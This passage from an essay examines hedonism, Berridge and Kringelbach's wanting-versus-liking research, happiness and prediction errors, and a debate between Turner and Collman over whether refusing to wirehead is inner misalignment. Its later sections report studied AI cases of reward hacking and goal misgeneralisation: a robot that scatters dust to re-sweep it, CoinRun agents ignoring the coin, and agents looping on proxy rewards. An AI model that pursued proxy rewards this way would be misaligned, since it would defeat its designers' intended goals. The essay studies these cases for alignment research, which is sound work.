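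Garson admits that Dickinson's results also fit inferential hedonism, because the rat may have stopped expecting the drink to be pleasant. He prefers reinforcement hedonism because he has already rejected inferential hedonism on other grounds. He also admits that he has no argument against other mechanisms that strengthen desires without pleasure.

He says it would count against his view if dopamine were found to cause both pleasure and the strengthening of desires. Pleasure would then be a side effect of the process that trains people. The training would work just as well without it, and hedonists would be pursuing the side effect.

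### Wanting without liking

A hedonist might be maximising felt pleasure, the release of dopamine, or the sum of her rewards. We can find out which with a version of Turner's pizza test, in which we offer her a choice between pleasure without the reward signal and the reward signal without pleasure. A hedonist will take the pleasure, so she maximises the signal only as long as the signal accompanies pleasure.

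Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, collected evidence that dopamine and pleasure often do not occur together. They distinguish "liking", the brain's pleasure reaction to something, from "wanting", the pull of that thing and its cues on behaviour. Researchers can measure liking from facial expressions. Newborn babies, apes and rats all relax and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and grimace or gape at a bitter one.

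When researchers destroyed dopamine neurons in rats, leaving about 1 percent of the normal amount of dopamine, the rats still licked their lips at sugar as much as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, rate the pleasantness of sweet tastes as highly as other people do. People who take cocaine with a drug that disrupts dopamine may say they want the cocaine less, but they don't rate it as less pleasant.

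Extra dopamine increases wanting but has little effect on liking. Mutant mice with too much dopamine run harder for a sweet reward without showing more liking for it. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of dopamine drugs start to gamble, shop or pursue hobbies compulsively, but they typically do not report intense pleasure.

Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas, which Berridge and Kringelbach call hedonic hotspots. One takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, and measures about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting an opioid drug there can double a rat's liking reactions to sugar. An injection that stimulates dopamine in the same spot makes the rat just as keen to eat but leaves its liking unchanged. The liking circuit is also more fragile than the wanting circuit, which may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires, according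 to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

A rat's facial expression is not the same as felt pleasure, and Berridge and Kringelbach themselves think that liking reactions can occur without conscious feeling, even in people. The patients' ratings help address this problem, but wanting and liking seem to separate only partly in humans. Garson notes that nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something while expecting no pleasure from it.

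Cocaine and amphetamine are another difficulty, because they raise dopamine and people enjoy them. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that these drugs also release the brain's own opioids, which produce real liking, and that users may mistake intense wanting for pleasure, since a world where everything looks attractive might well seem euphoric. If they do, a hedonist could be wrong about whether she is enjoying herself. Researchers still treat wanting and liking as overlapping but distinct, as in *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review.

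So someone who maximised her dopamine might end up with strong desires and only ordinary pleasures. She might not be maximising reward either. If dopamine carries the prediction error, she would be maximising how far rewards exceed her expectations. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that dopamine carries the prediction error. They point out that experimenters usually keep their monkeys mildly thirsty, so the monkeys always want a cue more when it predicts more juice. The recordings therefore can't easily show whether the neurons respond to the prediction or to the wanting.

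### The electrodes

Rats will press a bar for current in their dopamine pathways, a behaviour known as self-stimulation that James Olds and Peter Milner discovered in the 1950s. This seems to be better evidence that pleasure and the reward signal are the same, and Olds called the electrode sites "pleasure centers". But in 1977, in his last publication, he wrote that it was still an open question whether the sites had anything like pleasure in common.

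Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested one version of the idea in 1991. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat, and some researchers thought it did so by making food taste better. During stimulation, Berridge and Valenstein's rats ate at least four times as much as usual but showed no more signs of liking sugar. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads as though it were bitter.

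This result concerns the taste of the sugar, and the current itself could still have felt good. To find out, Berridge and Kringelbach looked at the few humans who have had such electrodes. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted them in patients institutionalized for depression, schizophrenia and other conditions. He often gave the patients a button to stimulate themselves, and they typically pressed it eagerly. A strong craving for the next press would lead a patient to do the same, though people took the pressing as a sign of great pleasure.

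Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most "pleasure electrodes" produced wanting rather than pleasure. Their conclusion is not settled, because it reinterprets old reports about a small number of very ill people. They don't rule out that some electrode could produce real pleasure, but self-stimulation alone cannot show that one did.

The conclusion also depends on what pleasure is. Many philosophers think it is a feeling. Others think it involves an attitude. Chris Heathwood, for example, defines a sensory pleasure as any sensation that a person wants to be having while she has it. By that definition, if one of Heath's patients wanted the sensation the current was giving him, he was enjoying it. But he may have wanted only to press the button again, and even by that definition, wanting the next sensation does not make the present one pleasant.

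### Happiness and prediction errors

The quantities in RL also seem to affect how happy people feel, though not in the way Turner would need. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people while they played a game for money. On each of 150 trials, the players chose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three trials, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100.

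The players started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. Their happiness did not rise with their wealth. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. It did go up and down a good deal during the game, and the researchers could explain about half of this variation with a simple formula:

happiness = w₀ + w₁C + w₂E + w₃P

C stands for recent certain rewards, E for the expected values of recent gambles, and P for recent prediction errors, the differences between what gambles paid and their expected values. The researchers estimated each weight w separately for each player. "Recent" means that the effect of each event fades from trial to trial. For a typical player, it shrank to 61 percent of its previous size with every trial, so a pound won five trials ago had 8 percent of the effect of a pound won just now.

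All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expectations. This explains why getting nothing can feel good or bad. A player who gambles on winning £2 or nothing expects £1, so getting nothing is £1 worse than expected, and happiness falls. If the gamble is between losing £2 and nothing, getting nothing is £1 better than expected, and happiness rises.

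The researchers then checked whether players were just reporting how well they thought they were doing. They ran the game again with the current earnings always on the screen, and prediction errors still had the same effect. In a phone version, 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. Again, earnings rose on average and happiness did not. In 2021, Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed the results in a preregistered replication, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

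Suppose a person can choose between two sequences of ten days. In the first, the reward is 5 every day. In the second, it is 0 on the first day and rises by 1 each day to 9. In either sequence, she expects a reward of 5 on the first day, and after that she expects each day's reward to be the same as the previous day's.

| | Ten days at 5 | Ten days rising from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 50 | 45 |
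| Total of her daily expectations | 50 | 41 |
| Total prediction error | 0 | +4 |

The first sequence never surprises her. In the second, the first day is 5 worse than she expected, and each of the other nine is 1 better. If her feelings simply follow the prediction error, a hedonist will choose the rising days. A reward maximiser will choose the steady ones, and discounting later rewards won't change that choice, because the rising sequence puts its largest rewards last.

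Taken literally, this hedonist would have strange preferences. If she expects each day's reward to match the previous day's, the rewards in between cancel out when her prediction errors are added up, leaving the last reward minus her first expectation. With a first expectation of 5, nine days at 0 followed by one day at 10 would give her a total of +5, so she would prefer them to either of the other sequences.

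The formula that Rutledge and colleagues found is less extreme, because expecting something good also makes people happier. If we treat each day as a gamble and ignore how its effect carries over to later days, we can score a sequence by adding up the weighted expectations and errors. With a weight of 1 on expectations and 3 on errors, the steady days score 50 and the rising days score 41 + 12 = 53, so the hedonist still chooses differently from the reward maximiser. The nine bad days and one good day score only 20. With weights of 1 and 2, the rising days score 49, and the two people agree. They disagree only if the weight on expectations is less than four ninths of the weight on errors. Guaranteed rewards also had their own positive weight, so a guaranteed 5 a day would make the steady sequence more attractive. Maximising happiness and maximising total reward can therefore lead to different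 choices, but how often they do so in real life depends on weights that nobody has measured outside such games.

*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) suggests that happiness is even further from reward than this. Its 75 players bet on races between two cars. The prize for each car was shown on the screen and changed at random, but the players had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. If a player thought her car had an 80 percent chance and it won, the result was 0.2 better than she had predicted, whatever the size of the prize. This error about winning explained the players' happiness better than the error about points did. The players still considered the size of the prizes when they chose a car, so they were working for points even though their happiness depended more on whether they won and how surprising the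 result was.

Both studies measured moods that changed within minutes, and they leave the connection with dopamine uncertain. In the 2014 study, activity in the ventral striatum during the game predicted later happiness, but the researchers found no significant evidence that prediction errors affected happiness through this activity. They also cite an experiment in which L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, did not improve the mood of healthy volunteers. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports a later experiment by Rutledge and others in which a drug that raised dopamine strengthened the effect of prediction errors on happiness. These results are compatible if dopamine affects how strongly people react to good and bad news without making them happier overall.

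### Redefining the hedonist

A defender of Turner could reply that by "hedonist" he means a person who maximises the reward signal, however it feels. The word can be defined this way, but then "hedonists are aligned with their reward system" is true only by definition.

Defining a hedonist as someone who maximises the reward signal also removes the reason for thinking that there are any hedonists. Turner's remark sounded obviously true because we all know of people who seem to live for pleasure, but nobody can identify a person who maximises a signal that neuroscientists have yet to identify. The definition may also fit the wrong people best. If the signal is dopamine, a patient who gambles compulsively and hardly enjoys it might be a better hedonist than someone who spends his life on good food and company.

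In a similar case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the claim that "is motivated" just means "aims at pleasure" to Humpty Dumpty's habit of making words mean whatever he chooses. Garson considers the same objection to his own theory, since a reinforcement hedonist could use "pleasure" to mean whatever strengthens desires. He answers that his theory could turn out to be false, because a desire could conceivably grow stronger without pleasure, as may happen in drug addiction. Turner could answer in the same way by keeping the ordinary meaning of "hedonist" and predicting that hedonists get more of the signal than other people, but he would need to measure the signal to support that prediction.

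### Weak and strong wireheading drives

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes defines a weak wireheading drive as the desire for a higher reward signal, other things equal, and a strong one as wanting a higher reward signal and caring about nothing else. He warns against equating either drive with hedonism, because he thinks feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship with the reward signal. Even if pleasure and the reward signal were the same, he says, almost everyone would have only the weak drive, since people like to feel good but also care about other things.

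For example, a woman with a weak drive would accept a little extra reward if she lost nothing by it, but might refuse a large amount if it meant losing interest in her children. With a strong drive, she would accept that loss for the smallest increase in reward. If nearly everyone has a weak drive, Turner's division between hedonists and other people becomes a matter of degree, and few people we call hedonists are near the extreme. An ethical hedonist like Bentham, who thought that everyone's happiness counts, could not consistently have the strong drive, because he would have to give up some of his own pleasure whenever this brought more pleasure to others.

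### The hedonist's own case

Hedonists claim that pleasure is good because of how it feels. They have never claimed to be pursuing a brain signal, so their view doesn't depend on whether they do. The philosopher Roger Crisp argues that few serious thinkers have denied that innocent pleasure is good, while they have always disagreed about the value of everything else. A hedonist can add that we can explain why friendship or health is good by saying that it makes life more pleasant, but nobody needs a further reason why pleasure is good.

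A critic can reply that friendship is good because of what friends are to each other, and that the pleasure is extra. Robert Nozick asked people to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked, such as having friends, while they floated in a tank. He thought that we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, as well as have the experiences. A convinced hedonist would say that a life in the machine could be just as good as the same life outside it. Many people find this hard to accept, but their objection is to valuing only experience, and it would apply even if the brain had no reward signal.

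The research on wanting and liking might even be useful to a hedonist. She could learn from it that a strong desire is poor evidence of a great pleasure, and that some cravings are not worth satisfying. She might also learn from the happiness studies to expect less. But players who chose a gamble with good odds were happier even if they never found out the result, so someone who expects little misses the pleasure of looking forward to things.

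A hedonist may also not appear to be pursuing pleasure. People who aim directly at pleasure often get less of it than they otherwise would, which philosophers call the paradox of hedonism, so a sensible hedonist might devote herself to her work and her friends and rarely think about pleasure. If a surgeon offered her an electrode, she would want to know whether it would make her feel wonderful or only make her want to press the button again. Given what happened to the rats, she could well refuse it for the sake of pleasure.

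## Whether refusing to wirehead is inner misalignment

Turner counted people who do not want to wirehead as inner-misaligned with their own steering system. His argument has four premises:

1. The steering system trains people by giving feedback on what they do and think.
2. The objective that this feedback encodes is the maximisation of the feedback.
3. A trained system that pursues something other than the objective of its training is inner-misaligned.
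4. Most people do not pursue the maximisation of the feedback.

If all four premises are true, most people are inner-misaligned. Collman accepted the first but thought we learn nothing useful from it, because the brain's criterion is clearly not the maximisation of total discounted reward. The fourth depends on what counts as wireheading, though it looks obvious. Turner and Collman argued mostly about the second and third.

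### The sugar circuit

To defend the second premise, Turner imagined a girl with a crude brain circuit that activates when she is hungry and her taste buds send the right signal. Only a lollipop ever activates it, so she learns to like lollipops. But the circuit's objective doesn't seem to be to lick lollipops, because the same circuit would have taught her to like chocolate, or electrical stimulation of her taste buds, if that were all she had ever had. Turner concluded that the circuit encodes the maximisation of its own activations, because "that's the optimal policy".

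The first half of this is convincing. What the girl likes depends on her history as well as on the circuit, so we can't infer what the circuit encodes from her likes alone. The circuit activates in all three childhoods, but in all three it also strengthens whatever she did just before it activated. We can describe that effect without mentioning a maximum. Someone could also say that the objective is sugar in the mouth of a hungry child, and that the electrical stimulation sets the circuit off by mistake, as burnt toast does a smoke alarm.

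Turner chose activation because RL theorists define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return. But that definition treats the signal as a score for the girl's behaviour, and he and Collman disagreed about whether a signal that trains her is also a score.

His proposal also has the odd consequence that, if the circuit's objective is the number of its activations, the girl ought to take a drug that keeps her hungry. The circuit activates only when she is hungry. Suppose it activates once per mouthful and she is full after ten mouthfuls. Three meals a day then bring 30 activations, and the drug would let her reach 100.

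*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a cleaning robot with a similar problem. It has learned to value the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, so, given the chance, it scatters the dust and sweeps it up again. We would say the robot has learned the wrong objective. A circuit that gets hungry children to eat is unlikely to define an objective that would keep them hungry. This doesn't refute Turner, since engineers often write reward functions with absurd optimal policies and still call them reward functions. But an engineer's reward function is an objective because the engineer uses it as one, and nobody uses the sugar circuit that way.

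### Collman's answer and his correction

Collman first replied that the objective encoded by the steering system is "whatever behaviour the steering system tends to produce". In an RL program, he said, this is similar to maximising the score, because engineers design the program to steer towards high total reward. Other systems may choose between plans in an entirely different way. He thought it silly to call their behaviour misaligned just because it differs from what they would do if they chose by expected total reward.

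He suggested that people choose based on something more like reward in the moment. A person may work instead of having fun because the thought of working is more rewarding at that moment, and may refuse to wirehead because the thought of it is unpleasant. He called this idea essentially vacuous because he saw no way to measure such a reward except by looking at what the person chose.

If Byrnes is right about the brain, the claim that a person refuses to wirehead partly because of her reward circuitry could in principle be tested. On his account, the steering system responds to thoughts, such as the thought of eating a salty cracker, and a neuroscientist could in principle record the response before she chooses. If the thought of an electrode produced a strongly negative response, her reward circuitry would be discouraging her from wireheading. She would then be refusing partly because of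 the feedback that Turner thinks she is failing to pursue.

When Turner explained that he meant only the hardcoded circuitry, Collman realised that he had been thinking of the learned system, which is the outcome of any misalignment. He marked his comment as "at least mildly confused" and referred readers to a later one. He needed to make this correction because, if the objective is whatever a whole adult brain tends to do, everything a person does fits it by definition and nobody could be misaligned.

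In the later comment, he kept his formula but applied it to the original, innate system. He now thought the key factor was how people sample trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions from which they learn. Humans have no mechanism that samples trajectories in a way we would expect to make people maximise reward.

A simulated mouse shows why sampling matters. It can eat cheese, for a reward of 1, or press a lever that sends a 10 directly to its reward input. Its estimates for both actions start at 0, and its learning rate is 0.5. It tries the cheese first, which raises that estimate to 0.5. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will never press the lever. If it instead picks an action at random one time in ten, it will press the lever after about twenty steps on average. That first press raises the lever's estimate to 5, and from then on the mouse presses it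 almost all the time.

People are more like the first mouse. Few have ever had access to an electrode, and nobody chooses at random from everything they could do. A person can also think about the lever in advance and decide to stay away from it.

Turner had already pointed out that real RL agents are often in the same position. He wrote that an agent is not actually maximising reward unless it has met the conditions of a mathematical guarantee or plans by brute force. The usual guarantees require the learner to try every action in every state again and again, and few programs outside small simulations do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that programs maximise reward and people do not, but it doesn't support his second premise. If a learner's experience would never turn it into a maximiser, we need some other reason to say that its training encoded maximisation.

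### Collman's two conditions

Collman thought a claim of inner misalignment has two requirements. First, we should expect the system to maximise some quantity in the limit, under its learning conditions. Second, the system must have learned to pursue a proxy for that quantity, so that it no longer maximises the quantity itself under different conditions. He thought people don't meet the first requirement.

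*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which includes the maze with the cheese in the upper right corner, also describes an agent that plainly meets both. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin brings a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

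Nobody has shown that people come close to maximising their reward signal even in ordinary life, without electrodes. But Collman's first condition may be too strict, since Hubinger and colleagues expect only that a learned optimiser will eventually score highly on its training data. People might meet that standard, since most get food, warmth and company, but we can't tell without knowing how the brain weighs them.

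The answer also depends on the learning conditions. If everyone had to try an electrode many times, perhaps most people would learn to press the button eagerly, as Heath's patients did. Turner could then say that human learning does lead to wireheading if the sampling is thorough, and that people who refuse just haven't been through the training. The CoinRun agents were in a similar situation. They became much better at going for the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2 percent of the training levels.

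This is probably the best case for Turner's comparison. But Collman can reply that the CoinRun agents maximised reward on the levels they had played, whereas people would need training that almost nobody has had.

Another difference is that the CoinRun agents had stopped learning by the time they were tested, while people never stop learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that keeps learning while it is rewarded for chopping down trees. New trees grow faster when more trees are left. At first the agent chops so badly that any improvement brings more reward. It then becomes good enough to destroy nearly all the trees, gets almost no reward for a long time, and finally learns to leave some standing.

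Shah and colleagues count the destructive period as a case of a misgeneralised goal, although further learning corrected it. A person's refusal of the electrode might likewise be a temporary misalignment if it would disappear after a few presses. She would probably regard that change as an addiction, and her wish to avoid it is one reason the further training doesn't happen.

### Which definitions count non-wireheaders

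Hubinger and colleagues set out the inner alignment problem in a 2019 paper that describes two levels of optimisation. A base optimiser, such as the training procedure for a neural network, searches through possible programs and selects them by a base objective. Sometimes the selected program is also an optimiser, which searches through possible plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a program a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is how to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A bottle cap, by contrast, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it has no mesa-objective that could differ from its designer's purpose.

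People search through plans, and Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example of a mesa-optimiser, with evolution as the base optimiser. They give a decision not to have children as a possible case of misalignment, but add in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Turner's version replaces evolution with the learning within one brain.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, the base objective in RL is generally the expected return. If we apply this to the brain, Turner's second premise follows, and a person who turns down the electrode counts as "pseudo-aligned", meaning that what she pursues agreed with the base objective in training but does not in every situation. For example, she may pursue sweets because they have always come with the reward signal.

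On this definition, however, a hedonist is also pseudo-aligned if she wants pleasure rather than the signal itself, since one can occur without the other. Nearly everyone would then be misaligned, including the people Turner used as his contrast.

It is also unclear whether the convention applies to the brain. The base objective is the criterion the base optimiser uses to select between programs. An engineer who trains an RL agent chooses a procedure meant to increase expected return. The brain's learning may also tend to increase expected return, or it may only strengthen whatever came shortly before a reward. In the second case, it is unclear whether the brain's learning selects for anything as far-sighted as the return.

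The two papers on goal misgeneralisation look at behaviour instead. For Langosco and colleagues, an agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent gets low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably but seems to be optimising a different reward. To test for this, they ask which of two hypotheses better explains what the agent does:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ (tau) is the agent's path through the environment. The left side is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, and the right side is its probability if the agent is a device that follows a fixed policy without being optimised for any goal. If the left side is larger on average and the reward is low, the goal has misgeneralised.

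A person who refuses an electrode certainly acts as though she has goals, but whether her reward is low depends on what it is compared with. If she gets 30 units of reward a day and the electrode would give her 1,000, her reward is low compared with what she could have, but it is as high as it has ever been. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin, by contrast, gets no reward.

Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but to behave in a way that fits another goal and not the intended one. They count an agent as capable if a little extra training would be enough for it to achieve the intended goal. The agent does not have to represent its goal or have anything like a desire.

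"Goal Misgeneralization" (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and, in training, can follow an expert that knows the order. When the expert is replaced with a partner that always goes the wrong way, the agent follows it and collects more and more negative reward, although it can observe the reward. When the agent's view is instead turned upside down, it gets stuck near one edge of the map, which the paper counts as a failure of capability. A person who has read that an electrode would increase her reward signal and still refuses it resembles the agent that follows the wrong partner, because she has the information and the ability to get more reward but carries on as before.

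The difference is that somebody wanted the agent to visit the spheres in the right order. All these behavioural definitions refer to an intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also describes goal misgeneralisation as competent progress towards a high-level goal other than the intended one. It adds that a better model of the world can make the problem worse, because the agent plans more competently for the wrong goal. Similarly, a person who learned more about electrodes might become better at avoiding them, so her refusal need not come from ignorance. But her refusal is misgeneralisation only if somebody or something intended her to accept.

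Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that whether an agent has misgeneralised can depend on what its designers intended. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. They count this as misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. If its designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would have been correct generalisation. In ordinary life, sugar and the activation of the sugar circuit come together, as the line and the colour did in training. An electrode can activate the circuit without sugar, and nobody's intention settles which of the two the girl should pursue.

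| Definition | When it counts a person who refuses a safe electrode |
|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | If the brain's learning selects for total reward signal |
| Langosco and colleagues | If total reward signal is the intended objective, and an ordinary life has low reward |
| Shah and colleagues | If total reward signal is the intended goal |
| Collman's two conditions | If human learning would lead to maximisation in the limit |

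Turner's third premise is more or less true on any of these definitions, as long as we can say what the training objective is. His conclusion follows only if that objective is the one he specifies in his second premise. If the intended goal is survival instead, refusing to wirehead is the correct generalisation, and a person who kept pressing the button until she starved would have a misgeneralised goal.

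### Signals that work without being maximised

Collman rejected the second premise on evolutionary grounds, writing that "Our reward signals weren't 'designed' to be maximised, only to work". Evolution acts on what animals actually do, so it selected the signals that increased fitness given how animals respond to them, rather than those that would have increased fitness if animals had maximised them.

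Suppose that some apes get a reward signal only when they eat fruit, and others also get a small one whenever they reach a fruit tree. The first apes learn slowly, because they learn nothing until they come across fruit by luck, and they eat 6 pieces a day. The others soon learn to find trees, and eat 8, so evolution favours the second signal. Apes that maximised reward perfectly might eat 10 pieces a day with the first signal. With the second, they might walk back and forth between trees all day and eat nothing, if arriving at trees brought reward faster than eating did. But no such apes exist, so these last two outcomes don't affect which signal evolves.

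Research on artificial agents supports the idea that a less accurate reward can produce better results. According to 2010 work by Satinder Singh and others, cited by Langosco and colleagues, agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they learn from a proxy for it.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To learn not to stub her toe, she would have to work out that doing so slightly reduces her chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child with an innate dislike of pain can learn the same lesson without that calculation.

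Turner replied that this was part of his own argument but did not seem related to what he had been saying. He has a point, because a reward function can have a maximum that nobody would want anyone to reach. We also can't conclude from the evolutionary argument that refusing an electrode is an adaptation, since our ancestors never had the chance to accept one.

"Failure" is an odd word for what Turner described, because if a system is both outer-misaligned and inner-misaligned, the two faults can cancel out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a simulated cyclist from 1998 that got reward for moving closer to its goal instead of for reaching it. It learned to circle the goal indefinitely. A second cyclist with the same reward function that rode to the goal would have collected less reward. By the 2019 definition it could count as inner-misaligned,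 even though it would have done what its designers wanted.

### Maximising a reward that mixes means with ends

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which an agent that maximises a slightly inaccurate reward produces the worst possible result. The argument from evolution would matter less if slight inaccuracies in the reward led to only slightly bad results.

The agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. In the first two, the agent can stay or try to move on. Each attempt to leave the common state has only a small probability of success, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. From the instrumental goal it can go straight to the terminal goal, and it then returns to the common state.

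Suppose M is 100 and the wait in the common state averages 98 steps. A full round then takes 100 steps on average and brings a reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. This is the best the agent can do. The worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which brings −1 per step.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the large reward comes right after it. Suppose that the designer confuses the two a little and gives the agent a proxy reward, r̂, that mixes the true reward r with the value V:

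r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The number β (beta) is the degree of confusion. In this example, value is the total reward above the long-run average that the agent can expect from a state onward. The table shows it relative to the common state. With β = 0.05, the proxy is 95 percent reward and 5 percent value.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.02 | 3.90 |
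| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.01 | 99.95 |

The proxy still gives the terminal goal by far the largest reward. But a full round now earns 3.90 + 99.95 in 100 steps, or about 1.04 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.90 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step. With these numbers, a β of just over 2 percent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the degree of confusion, the worst result follows if M is large enough and the wait is long enough.

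Something similar happened with a real program in an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but its learned reward function rewarded it for being high on the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues write about AI systems that learn their reward from human choices, but they also mention research on evolved rewards. These are often given for means as well as ends, because this speeds up learning. Courtship, for example, is a means to having children but is much easier to repeat, so a person who maximised an innate reward for courtship might never have children.

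The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and states with high value but low reward are easy to stay in. Human life seems to have both features, but nobody has worked out what would follow from maximising a real person's reward signal.

The example supports Collman's view that a signal can be useful to a creature that learns from it and disastrous for one that maximises it. It doesn't refute Turner's definition. The agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever is perfectly aligned with its proxy reward, while an agent that moved on would be misaligned with the proxy but get far more of the true reward. If people are misaligned with their steering systems in this sense, that may be good. Pope had made much the same point when he proposed producing such a misalignment on purpose.

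### What a brain could be aligned with

By 20 April 2022, another discussion on the forum, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, had taken up the same subject. One answer claimed that the brain is "not inner aligned, not even close", and explained the fear of wireheading by the brain's pruning of unused circuits. On this account, a person's values are, in effect, strategies for activating her reward circuitry. If she found a far better strategy, the circuits behind the old ones would fall out of use and be pruned, so circuits that steer her away from wireheading tend to last longer. Another commenter thought this claim about self-preserving circuits was "pretty strong".

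A third objected that wireheading makes a person vulnerable, so avoiding the electrode now may bring more pleasure later. This is a problem for Turner's fourth premise. Suppose an electrode gives its user 100 units of reward a day, but she stops eating and dies after ten days, with a total of 1,000 units. If she refuses it, she gets 5 a day for another forty years, or 73,000. Without discounting, refusing maximises her total reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the electrode is worth about 651 units and the ordinary life about 50, so a maximiser would accept the electrode.

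The defender of the first answer replied by imagining a case without the danger, in which an AI does the wireheading for us, guarantees a very large total of future pleasure, and makes the world easy to predict. He still did not think such an AI would be successfully aligned. Somebody else added that most people's refusal to wirehead is not based on a calculation of their future pleasure, just as their refusal to kill one person for his organs is not based on a calculation of the effects on society. This seems right, so Turner can keep his fourth premise if he stipulates a safe electrode. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes also holds that an agent that plans ahead is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal. He sees a parallel with inner misalignment but does not think the two are identical, because most discussion of inner alignment concerns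 agents that learn without a model of the world.

The third commenter then raised a more basic question about what the brain is supposed to be aligned with. The process that trains it has no intentions or model of the world, and makes only simple, local changes to neural connections. This alone proves little, because the same is true of the procedures that train neural networks, and alignment researchers routinely speak of alignment there. Hubinger and colleagues say they generally think of the base optimiser, the procedure that does the training, as a straightforward algorithm and not as an intelligent agent. But a network's training procedure, unlike the brain's, has an objective that somebody wrote down.

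The commenter also asked where the base optimiser ends. Would people be aligned if they cut their pleasure sensors and stimulated the brain directly, or if they uploaded their brains into computers and wireheaded the simulation?

The question is a problem for Turner's own example, the sugar circuit, which he said encodes the maximisation of its own activations. Stimulating the girl's taste buds would activate the circuit, at least while she was hungry. An electrode among her dopamine neurons is further along the pathway, and it could imitate the circuit's effect on her learning without activating the circuit. If the objective is the circuit's activity, a person with that electrode is no closer to it than anyone else, and she may be further away if she stops eating. Dopamine would be a different objective from the one Turner attributed to the circuit. So a person could refuse the electrode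 and still be aligned with her sugar circuit, or accept it and be misaligned.

Turner had inferred that something other than the steering system must be steering people who refuse to wirehead, and a few months later he and Pope proposed what it is. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their view that reinforcement forms human values, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, a person's reward circuitry activates when she sees a friend smile. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, and over time she comes to value the friendship. This explanation uses only the first of Turner's four premises. It would explain how the reward produced her values just as well if the reward had no objective from which they could depart.

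## Whether learning from reward produces a desire for reward

A friend's smile and the activity it causes in a person's reward circuitry happen together. According to Turner and Pope, the person comes to value the friendship. But the same learning could presumably have made her value the activity, and then she would want an electrode that produced it. Their theory needs some explanation of why learning from reward so often produces a desire for something other than reward.

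### An agent with editable desires

Byrnes offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent who starts with no desires, and a little demon in her head that can edit them. The agent learns how the world works, thinks up plans and carries out the one she finds most desirable. The demon can see the reward signal and the agent's estimate of how well she is fulfilling her desires. Whenever the two differ, it edits her desires to reduce the difference.

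Suppose an agent gives parties 10 points of desire, goes to one, and gets a reward of −5. The prediction error is the difference, −15. With a learning rate of 0.5, the demon, which stands for the learning rule applied after each prediction error, takes away 7.5 points, so she gives the next party only 2.5. Her desires correspond to her value function, together with a learned prediction of the reward at each step.

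The demon doesn't know what a party is, and it can't tell whether the music or the food was responsible. Byrnes suggests that it might just adjust the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. Deciding which thoughts or actions to strengthen after a reward is called credit assignment, and people's brains sometimes get it wrong. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and thinking she had found true love. Later that evening, she discovered that she was coming down with the flu.

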